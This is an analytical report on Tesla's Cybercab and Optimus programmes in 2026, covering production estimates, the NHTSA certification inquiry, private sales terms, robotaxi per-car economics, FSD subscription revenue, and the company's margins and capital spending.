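In July, Tesla listed the Cybercab line's capacity as more than 125,000 cars a year. That is what the installed equipment could build if everything worked, and Tesla warned that it is not the same as the current production rate. Tesla lists the same capacity for the Cybertruck, equivalent to more than 31,000 a quarter. But in the third quarter it built only 7,004 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, including the Cybertruck, according to production totals that 苏 reported.

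In the October figures, the Cybercab's listed capacity was unchanged from July, while the Model Y's at the same Texas factory had risen from 250,000 to 375,000. The Cybercab line makes up about 5% of Tesla's total car capacity, but Musk predicts that the Cybercab will be "most of our production" in the long term.

Tesla doesn't publish the number of Cybercabs it has built, so an estimate has to come from several partial counts.

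| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Dozens | Cars on the streets of Austin on launch day |
| 3 September | About 1,000 | The federal regulator's estimate for its inquiry |
| 21 October | "A few hundred" | Cars built for development, according to InsideEVs |
| Late November | 1,107 | Cars registered in Texas |

The first figure comes from ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) and the third from Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. The regulator's estimate looks high for September and may include cars Tesla was about to build. The Texas registrations are the most reliable count, but they may leave out test cars and cars in other states. Third-quarter production suggests an upper limit, since most of those 7,004 vehicles must have been Cybertrucks.

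The evidence is consistent with a total of 1,200 to 2,000 Cybercabs built by early December, or one or two of every thousand vehicles Tesla has built since April. Output may well be rising fast, but the burst of registrations in late November is poor evidence of it because companies often register cars in batches.

### Batteries, and enough work for the cars

The battery shortage that limits Tesla's other cars could also hold back the Cybercab. In April Tesla was short of packs, which combine many wired cells with cooling and electronics, but Vaibhav Taneja said the cells were not the limit.

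Tesla is making more of its own 4680 battery cells for the Cybercab, and it also uses them in the Semi and some Model Ys. Its Texas plant has a listed capacity of more than 40 gigawatt-hours of these cells a year. If a Cybercab's pack holds 50 kilowatt-hours, a plausible size for a small two-seater, 125,000 cars would need 6.25 gigawatt-hours, less than a sixth of the plant's listed capacity. Cell supply alone shouldn't stop the Cybercab line from reaching full output.

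A general battery shortage does not explain why Tesla has built so few Cybercabs so far. Tesla found packs for 457,387 Model 3s and Model Ys in the third quarter, so a thousand more would have been a tiny increase. The Cybercab's own pack may be in short supply, but it is more likely that production is low because the line is new and there is not enough work for the cars.

Tesla can sell any Model Y that its taxi service doesn't need, but it has no outlet for spare Cybercabs until private sales begin. It therefore makes sense to build Cybercabs only as fast as driverless mileage grows. At 200 miles a day each, or 1,400 a week, 400 cars could have driven all 558,000 miles of Tesla's best week up to mid-October. To keep a full year's output of 125,000 cars equally busy, weekly mileage would have to grow more than 300-fold.

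The line's capacity matters more under some forecasts than others. In about three months, the line could build the 30,000 robotaxis that Morgan Stanley assumes for 2030. Building the 8.1 million that ARK expects by 2031 would take 65 years, or four years even at the 2 million a year Tesla has considered.

### How a car becomes legal in the United States

In the United States, a carmaker itself certifies that its car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, lights, mirrors, crash protection and much else. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, checks afterwards, whereas in Europe a government authority must approve a new model before a company can sell it. A US carmaker breaks the law if it certifies a car when it would have known with reasonable care that the certificate was false.

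Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab complied with "all applicable" standards, and the dispute is largely about which standards apply. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself.

This argument is good for some rules. One standard covers turn signals that switch off when the driver straightens the steering wheel, and it is hard to see what it could require of a car without a steering wheel. The argument is less clear-cut for mirrors. They let a driver see behind the car, which the Cybercab does with cameras, but a regulator could still say the rule requires mirrors.

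The brake standard is much harder for Tesla to meet. It states that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control," and that sentence has no exception for a car that brakes by itself. Google raised a similar problem when it wanted to build cars without pedals. NHTSA replied in 2016 that it could treat the software as the driver under many standards but would have to rewrite the rules that required equipment such as a brake pedal.

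A company can instead ask NHTSA for an exemption, usually by showing that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Amazon's Zoox requested one for its vehicle, which also lacks conventional controls, and NHTSA granted it in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

Federal law has long limited such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year per maker. Tesla's present fleet of Cybercabs would fit under that limit, but its plans would exceed it, since the Texas line could build that many in about a week. An exemption would therefore have had little drawback for Tesla in 2026 apart from the wait, but it would be nearly useless for the mass production that supporters expect.

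### The federal inquiry

Tesla began testing production Cybercabs on public roads in the spring and gave employees rides around its Texas factory in July. It began paid rides in Austin on 3 September, with a launch event for invited guests. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day.

The inquiry, AQ26002, is an audit query, which means that NHTSA is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification and has not alleged a particular defect. NHTSA will also consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

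On 10 September NHTSA followed with a special order, a legal demand for answers under oath. An incomplete or false reply could cost Tesla up to $139 million. The order contains 21 requests, several of which CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* describes:

- Tesla must list every requirement it considered inapplicable and justify each decision.
- It must hand over any evidence that the car fails a standard, including tests it regards as invalid.
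- It must explain how the car meets the foot-brake rule, and how it complies without an exemption.
- It must say whether a person can drive the car with temporary controls, and whether it relied on such controls to certify it.

The questions about temporary controls have some basis, because Tesla has fitted some Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals to collect driving data. If Tesla certified the car with a brake pedal attached and then removed the pedal, it could violate a separate law against disabling required safety equipment. The order doesn't establish that Tesla did this.

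Tesla's reply was originally due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla replied, but the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) found no visible answer to any of the 21 requests. A legal argument about which rules apply to a driverless car hardly contains trade secrets, though test results and drawings may well do so. Because Tesla withheld its legal argument too, outsiders can only guess at its defence.

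### How the inquiry could end

If NHTSA accepted Tesla's reasoning and closed the case, Tesla could build as many Cybercabs as it liked. The agency seems unlikely to do so while the foot-brake rule stands. In its special order, it reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with that rule unless the car has a foot-operated brake.

NHTSA could also find that the car does not comply. Tesla would then have to stop selling it and recall those already on the road, unless it persuaded the agency that the violation made no difference to safety. Recalls normally involve repairs, which in this case might mean adding a brake pedal even though the car has no driver. Recalling 1,000 or 2,000 cars, nearly all of them Tesla's own, would be cheap, but losing the right to add more would be far more serious.

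The Zoox case suggests that a settlement is more likely. Zoox also certified its own vehicle at first, in 2022, and NHTSA began investigating the next year. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides and Zoox agreed to withdraw its claim of compliance. Zoox then applied for the broader exemption it received this July. If Tesla reached a similar settlement, it could keep its cars running but would probably have to accept a limit on new ones.

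New rules could also end the dispute. NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings over the past year, including ones on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said it fully supported automated vehicles but had to make sure companies followed the law. The existing standards stay in force until the agency finishes.

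Those rulemakings help Tesla politically, since a regulator about to abolish a requirement has little reason to ground a fleet over it. But they slightly weaken Tesla's legal case, because NHTSA would have less need to change the brake-pedal rule if that rule already exempted driverless cars. Agencies do sometimes amend a rule just to remove doubt, though.

The timing of the new rules matters more to Tesla than their wording. If they arrive before Tesla is building tens of thousands of Cybercabs a year, the inquiry will probably have done it little harm. If they take several years, as federal rules can, the 2,500 limit could become the main obstacle to the plan. By early December, NHTSA had announced no finding and Tesla had kept expanding. It was using Cybercabs in Dallas, and Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next places after Miami.

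### The offer to private buyers

When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, part of the appeal was that people could buy one and let it earn money as a taxi. On the October 2026 results call, however, Musk said that Tesla would own the "vast majority" of Cybercabs, and that the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster were the cars people would want to own. Lars Moravy said on the same call that Tesla still hoped to deliver some Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year. Potter reported that the first deliveries would be a small pilot to study how private ownership works.

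Tesla invited selected customers to order on 13 November. The terms, as set out by Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, and Herger (2026), in *Tesla Opens Orders for Cybercab*, were:

- The car costs $29,990, and the buyer pays a $1,000 deposit that Tesla will not refund.
- The driving software costs $299 a month, with the first month included, and the car cannot operate without it.
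- Tesla's order page showed deliveries in Austin, starting in December.

Over five years, the car and software together cost about $47,600, not counting electricity, insurance and repairs. After a little more than eight years, the owner will have paid more for the software than for the car.

A Cybercab owner who cancels FSD can't use the car at all, whereas owners of other Teslas can still drive themselves. Levin reported that the Cybercab will work only within mapped zones, so an owner who moves outside them may also be unable to use it. A second-hand buyer would need to live in one of those zones too, which could lower the resale price unless Tesla opens many more.

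In return, the buyer gets unsupervised driving, which no other private owner has. Tesla does not expect to offer it in customers' existing cars until the second quarter of 2027, so the first Cybercab owners would have it months before people who paid more for a Model Y. Levin noted that the Cybercab would also be the first self-driving car without a steering wheel or pedals to be sold to the public.

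Selling the Cybercab to private owners creates problems that Tesla avoids in its own fleet. Tesla's remote staff rescue its stuck taxis, but a private owner can't steer a stuck Cybercab because it has no steering wheel. On 3 December Musk conceded that Tesla had not finished the software that would let an owner rescue the car, and said he expected it in "a week or two". If NHTSA found that the Cybercab broke the rules, Tesla would also have to arrange repairs or refunds for customers, whereas it could just park its own cars.

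The first sales will be a poor measure of demand because Tesla chose who could order and plans to sell only "a few" this month. Gary Black's objection that hardly anyone buys two-seaters therefore remains untested. Musk expects wider sales in 2027. At the December meeting, he said the first private sales were still to come.

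## Whether Optimus can become a product

By December 2026 Tesla was taking orders for the Cybercab, but it had no price for its humanoid robot, Optimus, and no customer outside the company had one. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk guessed that Optimus might eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, the Cybercab 15% and everything else 5%, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). Even ARK, the most bullish of the forecasters, expects robots to earn less than a third as much as rides in 2031.

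Musk's estimate depends on the robot being able to do almost anything. On Tesla's July call he described a robot that could do a task after hearing a request or watching a video, with no programming. A robotaxi replaces only a driver, but a robot like that could compete for most of the world's manual work. In October 2025 he said such robots could end poverty and work as surgeons, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. Tesla has much plainer jobs in mind at first, and 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) lists industrial work that is dangerous, repetitive or runs around the clock, with homes to follow as output grows. A robot that could do only a few of those jobs might still sell, but it would not be the biggest product ever.

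### Learning by watching, then by trying

Tesla plans to train Optimus on video of people at work, refine it with careful demonstrations, and then have the robots practise in the Optimus Academy. The video is cheap and covers many tasks, but it doesn't record how hard a hand grips.

Robots in the Academy train by reinforcement learning. A robot attempts a task, often failing at first, and the training makes the actions that led to success more likely next time. Some of the practice takes place in simulation. Elluswamy expects this method to close the remaining gap between a human body and the robot's.

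Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for the Academy, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). If 10,000 of them practised for 20 hours a day, they would log 73 million hours in a year. Tesla's customers had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD by April, or about 330 million hours at an average of 30 mph. So the Academy could gather about as many hours within a few years, but they would be spread over many tasks instead of just driving, and Tesla would have to pay for the robots itself.

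The robots also have to withstand the practice. Musk said in October that Tesla must make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. If it did, Tesla would need 120,000 robots a year to keep 10,000 working. And because the design is still changing, the robots will do some of their early practice with hands that Tesla later replaces.

In early December Musk gave a live demonstration of "Groktimus", an AI that plays games by operating a computer, which he presented as technology for Optimus (함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*). It combines Tesla's vision software with Grok, the AI model of Musk's company SpaceX. This is somewhat relevant to Optimus because a factory robot will have to use touchscreens, but playing computer games doesn't test whether the robot can grip objects without dropping them.

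### From the Model S to the robot

Tesla (2026) announced in January that it would stop making the Model S and Model X and convert their lines in Fremont, California, to build a million robots a year. In April Musk explained the changeover. Workers began by dismantling the equipment that made the basic parts while the final assembly line was still finishing the last cars. They could remove the final assembly line only after those cars left in early May. Then they had to install, wire and test the new machines. Musk said doing all this in four months would be "an insanely fast speed".

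In October Tesla announced that Optimus production had begun, at most five and a half months after the last cars. That is slower than Musk's four months but still quick, although part of the line was not yet in place. According to 财联社, Tesla also wrote that its current manufacturing process was good enough for a commercial product. Musk expected reaching the full rate of a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, to take at least a year.

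Like the Cybercab, Optimus is starting slowly because its parts are new. Musk said in July that it had no existing supply chain, so Tesla has had to build one or make the parts itself. According to Tesla's April transcript, Musk counted 10,000 unique items, the slowest of which will set the pace. Tesla is also building most of the factory's machines. At the December meeting, Musk said some of Tesla's new ways of cutting gears were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones and still accurate to within micrometres.

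Tesla has begun building a second factory in Texas for the next version, Optimus 4. Its planned capacity is 10 million robots a year, according to Tesla's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Tesla built its ten-millionth car in the third quarter of 2026, so at full capacity the factory would make about as many robots each year as Tesla has made cars in its history. In April, Musk thought production might start around the summer of 2027.

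Even that might not be enough for Musk's 80%. Tesla's revenue is a little over $100 billion a year. If the rest of the company never grew, robots would have to bring in over $400 billion. At $30,000 each, about the Cybercab's price, Tesla would have to sell nearly 14 million robots a year, but the two factories together would build 11 million. Tesla could charge more, or add a monthly software fee as it does for the Cybercab.

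For now, the robots are for Tesla's own use. Tesla wrote in July that the first ones would collect training data in the Academy. Full-rate production would supply the whole Academy in a week or less, so a count of robots built would be a good measure of the line's progress. Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk didn't give a count in December.

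### Promised dates

Tesla once planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, according to Longport. The later forecasts in the table include one from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and one from Hawkins's *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026).

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build 5,000 robots in 2025 | By October 2025 | Musk reportedly gave up the target, mainly because of the hands |
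| Build 50,000 robots in 2026 | By October 2025 | No count, but the line had only just started in the autumn |
| Unveil the third version in February or March 2026 | October 2025 | No unveiling |
| Start the first production line before the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Met |
| Show the third version around the middle of 2026 | April 2026 | No unveiling |
| Start production in late July or August | April 2026 | Still "soon" in late July; Tesla announced the start in October |
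| Release a video of unscripted work within a month or two | October 2026 | In November Musk allowed himself two more months |
| Make Optimus useful outside Tesla in 2027 | April 2026 | Now due around the end of 2027 |

Tesla has kept to its factory schedule much better than to its schedule for unveiling the robot. The third version was eight months late by December, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026), and Musk still had no date for the unveiling. The public saw the design in September only because someone found pictures of it hidden in Tesla's Android app (Jin, 2026, *Tesla случайно показала робота Optimus Gen 3 до официального анонса*).

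Musk said in April that Tesla would wait to show Optimus until it was close to production, because competitors study every video frame by frame and copy what they can. That was reasonable at the time, but it is harder to accept now that production has begun.

The missing video matters more than the missing unveiling because it was meant to show the robot doing tasks that nobody had programmed. Musk first promised it for November or December. In mid-November he said it would come within two months, according to 中新经纬's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展* (2026). That moved the deadline to January 2027, and the video had apparently not appeared by the December meeting. When it comes, it will be only modest evidence unless Tesla also reports how many attempts it took, since the company could film many and publish only the best.

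### What Optimus can do today

There is very little public evidence that Optimus does useful work. In October 2025 Musk said that Optimus was walking around Tesla's engineering offices in Palo Alto at all hours and guiding visitors without human control (GMT8 Press). If so, the robot can balance and find its way around a familiar building, but guiding visitors requires little use of its hands. On 5 and 6 December 2026 Tesla showed an Optimus in London, where it waved to visitors (Modern Robotics, *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station*, 2026), but a wave looks the same whether it is autonomous, scripted or remote-controlled.

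Musk told investors in July that the robots in impressive internet videos were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. He said no humanoid robot could yet do general tasks, and that Optimus "will be the first one". In October he said Tesla was still working through problems with the design of the robot's AI. A new chip, AI5, with about ten times the computing power of the one in Tesla's current cars, should help from around April 2027.

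The hands may be harder to fix than the software. Fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate things and tough enough to do it all day. Musk pointed out that a robot's skin, unlike a human's, doesn't heal. A robot that grips something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes its hand more than 2.6 million times a year. One of Tesla's engineers said in October that the custom gears were still a reliability concern.

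Durability also decides whether the robot is worth buying. 凤凰网 reported that the cost of building an Optimus was approaching what Tesla expects for the Cybercab. Suppose a customer pays $30,000 and runs the robot for 20 hours a day. If it lasts a month, it costs $50 an hour before power and repairs, more than most American factory workers earn. If it lasts three years, the cost falls below $1.50 an hour, and the customer could accept a robot that works half as fast as a person.

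A walking robot may also fall over when it breaks down, whereas a robot arm bolted to the floor just stops. Musk described having to carry a 70-kilogram Optimus out "like a body".

### Robots that already have jobs

Musk says nobody is close to Tesla. Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics are at least as far along, though they face the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

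Some smaller companies had robots working for customers before Tesla's production line started. Figure, a Californian start-up, said in November 2025 that its robots had worked about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. The same month, Agility Robotics said its Digit robots had moved over 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. The Chinese company AgiBot announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025, although many of its robots are guides, performers or data collectors. These are the companies' own figures, and they are a year old.

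None of this refutes Musk's claim about general tasks. Loading the same parts onto the same fixture is a narrow job, and 1,250 hours is only about 30 working weeks for one person. But Tesla plans to sell Optimus for narrow, repetitive jobs first, where it will compete with robots that already have a record of doing such work.

Tesla's advantage over these start-ups is its factory. Even at a tenth of its planned rate, the Fremont line would make 100,000 robots a year, and none of the start-ups was close to that. But the advantage is small until the design settles, because a fast line would repeat any flaw in the hand across thousands of robots.

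### What would count as a product

Tesla now expects to have a "very useful" robot that it can build at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, and to start delivering robots to other companies at about the same time. High output alone won't show that Optimus can become a product, because Tesla can put thousands of robots into its own Academy and factories whether or not their work is worth what they cost.

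A sale at a normal price to a company outside Musk's group would be better evidence that Optimus can become a product. Tesla is discussing a merger with SpaceX, so an order from SpaceX would prove little. A repeat order would be stronger evidence than a first one, since companies often buy a few robots out of curiosity.

The price has to cover the cost of building and repairing the robot, and of any engineers Tesla sends with it. The robot also has to work unaided for long stretches. Musk thought in April that it could probably manage several hours between instructions, which would be enough for many factory jobs if it kept working through the whole shift. Tesla has not published the average number of hours between human interventions, counting remote control as an intervention, or the number of hours before a hand needs replacing.

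## What the new businesses could earn and what they cost

On reasonable assumptions, a Cybercab could earn Tesla about $12,000 a year, but it would lose money if fares fell by 50 cents a mile. Tesla's driver-assistance subscriptions bring in roughly $1 billion a year. The company spent $13 billion on factories, computers and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. It has enough cash to keep spending heavily for several years, even if the new businesses are late.

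### One Cybercab for a year

Tesla doesn't publish what a Robotaxi earns or costs, so any estimate is partly guesswork. Suppose a car drives 200 miles a day for 350 days a year, or 70,000 miles, and passengers pay for 60% of those miles. The car drives the rest empty, on its way to a customer, a charger or a depot. That leaves 42,000 paid miles a year.

The April ride of 2.25 miles cost $6.15, or $2.73 a mile, but short trips usually cost more per mile than long ones. Ordinary ride-hailing costs $1.71 a mile, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *无方向盘的特斯拉 Cybercab，开进真实世界* (2026), and Tesla will presumably want to charge less. At an assumed average of $1.50 a mile, the car would bring in $63,000 a year.

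虎嗅网 cites calculations by JPMorgan and Dolphin Research that put insurance at 20 to 35 cents a mile and cleaning and depots at 15 cents. The account below applies those rates to every mile, paid or empty. Shahan (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Is Super Efficient*, estimates electricity at only 2.6 cents a mile. According to 李, in *特斯拉Cybercab发布会点评*, Tesla designed the car to last 500,000 miles. The account below assumes it is retired after five years and 350,000 miles, because a taxi may be damaged or out of date before it wears out.

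| Cost | $ a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 6,000 | Assumed: $30,000, about the retail price, spread over five years |
| Electricity | 1,820 | Shahan's 2.6 cents a mile |
| Insurance | 19,250 | 27.5 cents a mile, the middle of 虎嗅网's range |
| Cleaning and depots | 10,500 | 虎嗅网's 15 cents a mile |
| Repairs and tyres | 3,500 | Assumed: 5 cents a mile |
| Remote staff | 9,450 | Assumed: one person at $30 an hour for every 20 cars, 18 hours a day |
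| Total | 50,520 | 72 cents per mile driven, or $1.20 per paid mile |

The profit is $12,480 before head-office costs, interest, tax and software development costs. The total of 72 cents a mile is within the range of 49 to 90 cents that Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives for the full cost.

An empty mile costs nearly as much as a paid one, so the result depends heavily on how well Tesla matches cars to passengers. In the next table, the costs and the 70,000 miles stay fixed, and only the fare and the share of paid miles change.

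| Share of miles paid | Profit at $1.00 a mile | Profit at $1.50 | Profit at $2.00 | Break-even fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −$22,520 | −$8,520 | $5,480 | $1.80 |
| 60% | −$8,520 | $12,480 | $33,480 | $1.20 |
| 80% | $5,480 | $33,480 | $61,480 | $0.90 |

A car that drives only 100 miles a day, with 60% of them paid and a $1.50 fare, would also lose money, about $1,500 a year, because the remote staff and the car cost the same as before.

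ARK forecasts about $93,000 in fares per car, which would require charging $2.21 for each of the 42,000 paid miles. That is more than ordinary ride-hailing costs today, so ARK must expect each car to drive many more paid miles.

### Tesla's target of 30 cents

Musk's goal is for the Cybercab to cost 20 cents a mile. Teslarati reported that this covers all costs, including energy, maintenance, cleaning, depreciation and insurance. On the October results call, managers described a path to 30 cents per paid mile, according to AlphaSense's *Tesla Inc Earnings* (2026). The two figures may represent the same target. If every mile driven costs 20 cents and passengers pay for two-thirds of them, each paid mile costs 30 cents.

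At 30 cents a paid mile, the car in the account would cost $12,600 a year and earn about $50,000. It would pay for itself in less than seven months, the kind of return supporters have in mind. But the car and its electricity alone cost $7,820 a year, which would leave $4,780 for all other costs, about a ninth of the amount the account includes for them.

Insurance is the cost that could fall the most. Tesla can insure its own fleet, so it will keep the savings if its taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do. Halving the insurance cost would save $9,625 a year per car. A rival that paid $80,000 per car would spend $10,000 a year more per car than Tesla over the same five years. A better safety record could therefore be worth nearly as much to Tesla as its cheaper car, though Waymo can compete on safety too.

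李 reported that Goldman Sachs thinks a Cybercab that costs $20,000 to $30,000 to build would save Tesla 5 to 30 cents a mile compared with rivals that pay $50,000 to $100,000 per car. The upper figure seems to depend on the cars having a short working life, since even an $80,000 difference in price comes to only 16 cents a mile over 500,000 miles. The bank also thinks the car's price matters less for now than whether the software can handle new areas.

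Even at a cost of 30 cents per paid mile, Tesla would lose 5 cents a mile if fares fell to 25 cents, the level ARK's Tasha Keeney expects them to reach eventually.

### Why sell a profitable taxi?

Tesla has also offered Cybercabs to companies that want to run their own fleets. *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one* (Lambert, 2026) compares the offer to the one that bankrupted MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company that had bet on Teslas becoming robotaxis.

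Tesla could build 100,000 Cybercabs for about $3 billion, a small part of its cash, so a shortage of money can't be its reason for selling profitable cars. A better explanation is risk. If fleet owners paid the $299 a month that private buyers pay, Tesla would collect $3,588 a year from each car whether or not the car made a profit. In the account above, Tesla would earn more by keeping the car at a fare of $1.50 but more by selling it at $1.00.

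In October, Musk planned for Tesla to keep the vast majority of the cars, which weakens Lambert's objection somewhat. It also means Tesla will bear most of the losses if fares bring in less than expected.

### When fares would show in the accounts

In their best week up to mid-October, Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without supervision. If riders paid $1.50 a mile for 60% of those miles, a full year at that pace would bring in about $26 million, which is what the whole company takes in every two hours or so.

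Tesla expects robotaxis to contribute significantly to revenue and profit in 2027. Musk thought the effect could become noticeable in the second quarter and grow in the second half, AlphaSense reported. An analyst on the call assumed that driverless miles would grow by about 15% a week, according to 苏. At that rate, fares would reach 1% of Tesla's revenue in late April, which is consistent with Musk's timing.

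However, driving those miles would take about 16,000 cars, and Tesla had probably built no more than 2,000 Cybercabs by early December. The factory could build the rest in under two months at its listed capacity, but it has never run close to that rate. The initial profit would also be small, about $200 million a year from 16,000 cars at $12,480 each. Tesla now spends that much on research in a week.

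### What FSD brings in

Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD (Supervised) users at the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier. Tesla labels the figure "Active FSD Subscriptions", but it also includes people who bought the software outright, according to a footnote in Tesla's July slides. Those buyers pay no monthly fee.

In July Vaibhav Taneja said 55% of users had bought the software outright and 45% were subscribers. If the split was the same in September, Tesla had about 783,000 subscribers. But it had stopped selling the software outright in most markets, so most of the roughly 260,000 users it gained over the summer were probably subscribers. If all of them were, Tesla had about 926,000 subscribers.

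The American subscription price was $99 a month in July 2025. If subscribers everywhere still paid that, yearly revenue would be between $930 million and $1.1 billion. That would be between 1% and 2% of Tesla's automotive revenue, which was $75 billion over the four quarters to September.

Subscriptions matter more to profit than to revenue. If they earn the 80% gross margin that Cathie Wood gives for software platforms, they would have contributed $740 million to $880 million a year in gross profit. Tesla's operating profit over the same four quarters was about $3.5 billion. This comparison overstates the software's contribution because Tesla books the cost of developing it separately as research.

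The best sign of growth is the share of new cars delivered with a software subscription, which rose in North America from over 55% in the second quarter to over 75% in the third. That share counts drivers who subscribe for a month the same as those who keep the software for years, and Tesla hasn't said how many still subscribe after six months.

The change to subscriptions also makes Tesla's current results look worse, because subscribers take several years to pay a similar amount to what outright buyers pay at once. Tesla warned in January that the change would reduce its automotive margins in the near term.

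If half of the 10 million cars Tesla has delivered had a $99-a-month subscription, the revenue would be $5.9 billion a year, well above the company's present operating profit. At the Cybercab's price of $299 a month, it would be $17.9 billion. Many of the older cars can't run the current software, so the $5.9 billion is some years away. The $17.9 billion also requires unsupervised driving in ordinary customers' cars.

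### Margins under pressure

For now, Tesla is paying for its new businesses out of a thin profit. The figures below come from Tesla's July slides and, for the third quarter of 2026, from 苏. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure.

| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Research and development ($ billion) | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.37 | 2.76 |
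| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 2.25 | 2.49 | 5.79 | 4.73 |
| Free cash flow ($ billion) | 3.99 | 1.44 | −1.09 | 1.53 |
| Cash and short-term investments ($ billion) | 41.6 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 45.4 |

Research spending rose by $1.13 billion in a year, more than the fall in operating profit. Higher gross margins on cars offset some of the increase, but the loss of regulatory credits reduced profit further. Taneja expects running costs to keep rising until Tesla begins selling the new products.

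The partial recovery in the third quarter was probably weaker than it looked. Tariff refunds and lower estimates of warranty costs helped lift the energy business's gross margin to 33%, while Taneja considers the low to mid 20s normal. If that margin had been 23%, Tesla's overall operating margin would have been about 1.5%, roughly the same as in the second quarter.

Net income is an even worse guide. Tesla's second-quarter net income of $1.1 billion included a $1 billion gain on its shares in SpaceX. The company also earned $422 million in interest on its savings that quarter, more than its operating profit of $398 million.

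Tesla's profit figures don't yet reflect all of its capital spending, because a company spreads the cost of a factory over the years it expects to use it. If Tesla spends $20 billion this year on assets that last ten years on average, that adds $2 billion a year to its costs. Computers wear out faster than buildings, so the added cost could be higher in the early years.

### Where the $20 billion goes

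Tesla began 2026 planning to spend more than $20 billion on capital projects, including six factories. It raised the figure to more than $25 billion in April and repeated it in July. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* that the company went back to more than $20 billion in October.

Tesla had spent $13.01 billion by the end of September. To reach even the lower figure, it would need to spend about $7 billion in the fourth quarter, more than in any other quarter of the year.

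Taneja's spending list includes robotaxis, Optimus production, solar-panel factories, a chip plant and computers for training AI, on top of the usual spending on car factories. Cybercabs that Tesla keeps also count as capital spending. They bring in no money when they leave the factory, so building 125,000 a year at $30,000 each would tie up $3.75 billion annually.

Tesla is spending heavily on computing centres this year. In October, it had enough computers installed in Texas to draw a little over 225 megawatts of electricity, and it planned to have 400 megawatts by the end of December.

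The chip projects have barely started. Tesla's research plant in Austin is meant to print circuit patterns and make, package and test logic and memory chips in one building. Engineers could try a new design and correct it quickly, without sending it from company to company. Tesla had ordered equipment by July. Musk expects to start commissioning the machines in the first half of 2027 and to have the first test chips that May or June.

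Terafab, the joint project with SpaceX, is supposed to take this work into mass production. In April, Tesla described it as the largest chip factory ever built. Musk hopes it will produce useful chips in volume around the third quarter of 2028.

That would be too late for the first Optimus line, which could reach its full rate of a million robots a year around the end of 2027. Tesla will have to rely on Samsung and TSMC until then. On the July call, Musk thanked both for putting tens of billions of dollars into American plants that will make chips for Tesla. If Terafab is to be larger than those plants, Tesla and SpaceX will probably need tens of billions of dollars too, and Tesla's share could easily exceed everything it is spending this year.

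### Thrift or delay

In April, Tesla warned that its free cash flow would be negative for the rest of the year. It was negative in the second quarter, but in the third Tesla took in $1.53 billion more than it spent. Analysts had expected it to spend $4.92 billion more than it took in, according to KSL's *Tesla posts surprise positive cash flow on lower-than-expected AI spending*.

Cash flow was $6.45 billion above forecasts. Capital expenditure was $2.8 billion below them, which explains less than half of the difference. Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com attributed the surprise to "spending billions less than planned" rather than to better profits, and he was right about profits.

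Most of the rest was timing. Lambert calculated that changes in working capital added $2.59 billion to free cash flow. Working capital is the money a company has tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills, less what it owes its suppliers. Tesla released cash that quarter by selling cars from inventory, but it had only 11 days' supply left at the end. Without the $2.59 billion, free cash flow would have been about minus $1.1 billion, much closer to April's warning.

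Tesla had also received equipment and building work that it hadn't paid for. Lambert put those unpaid bills at $3.67 billion, up from $2.63 billion in June. So Tesla's third-quarter spending looked about $1 billion lower than it was, and Tesla will have to pay that amount later.

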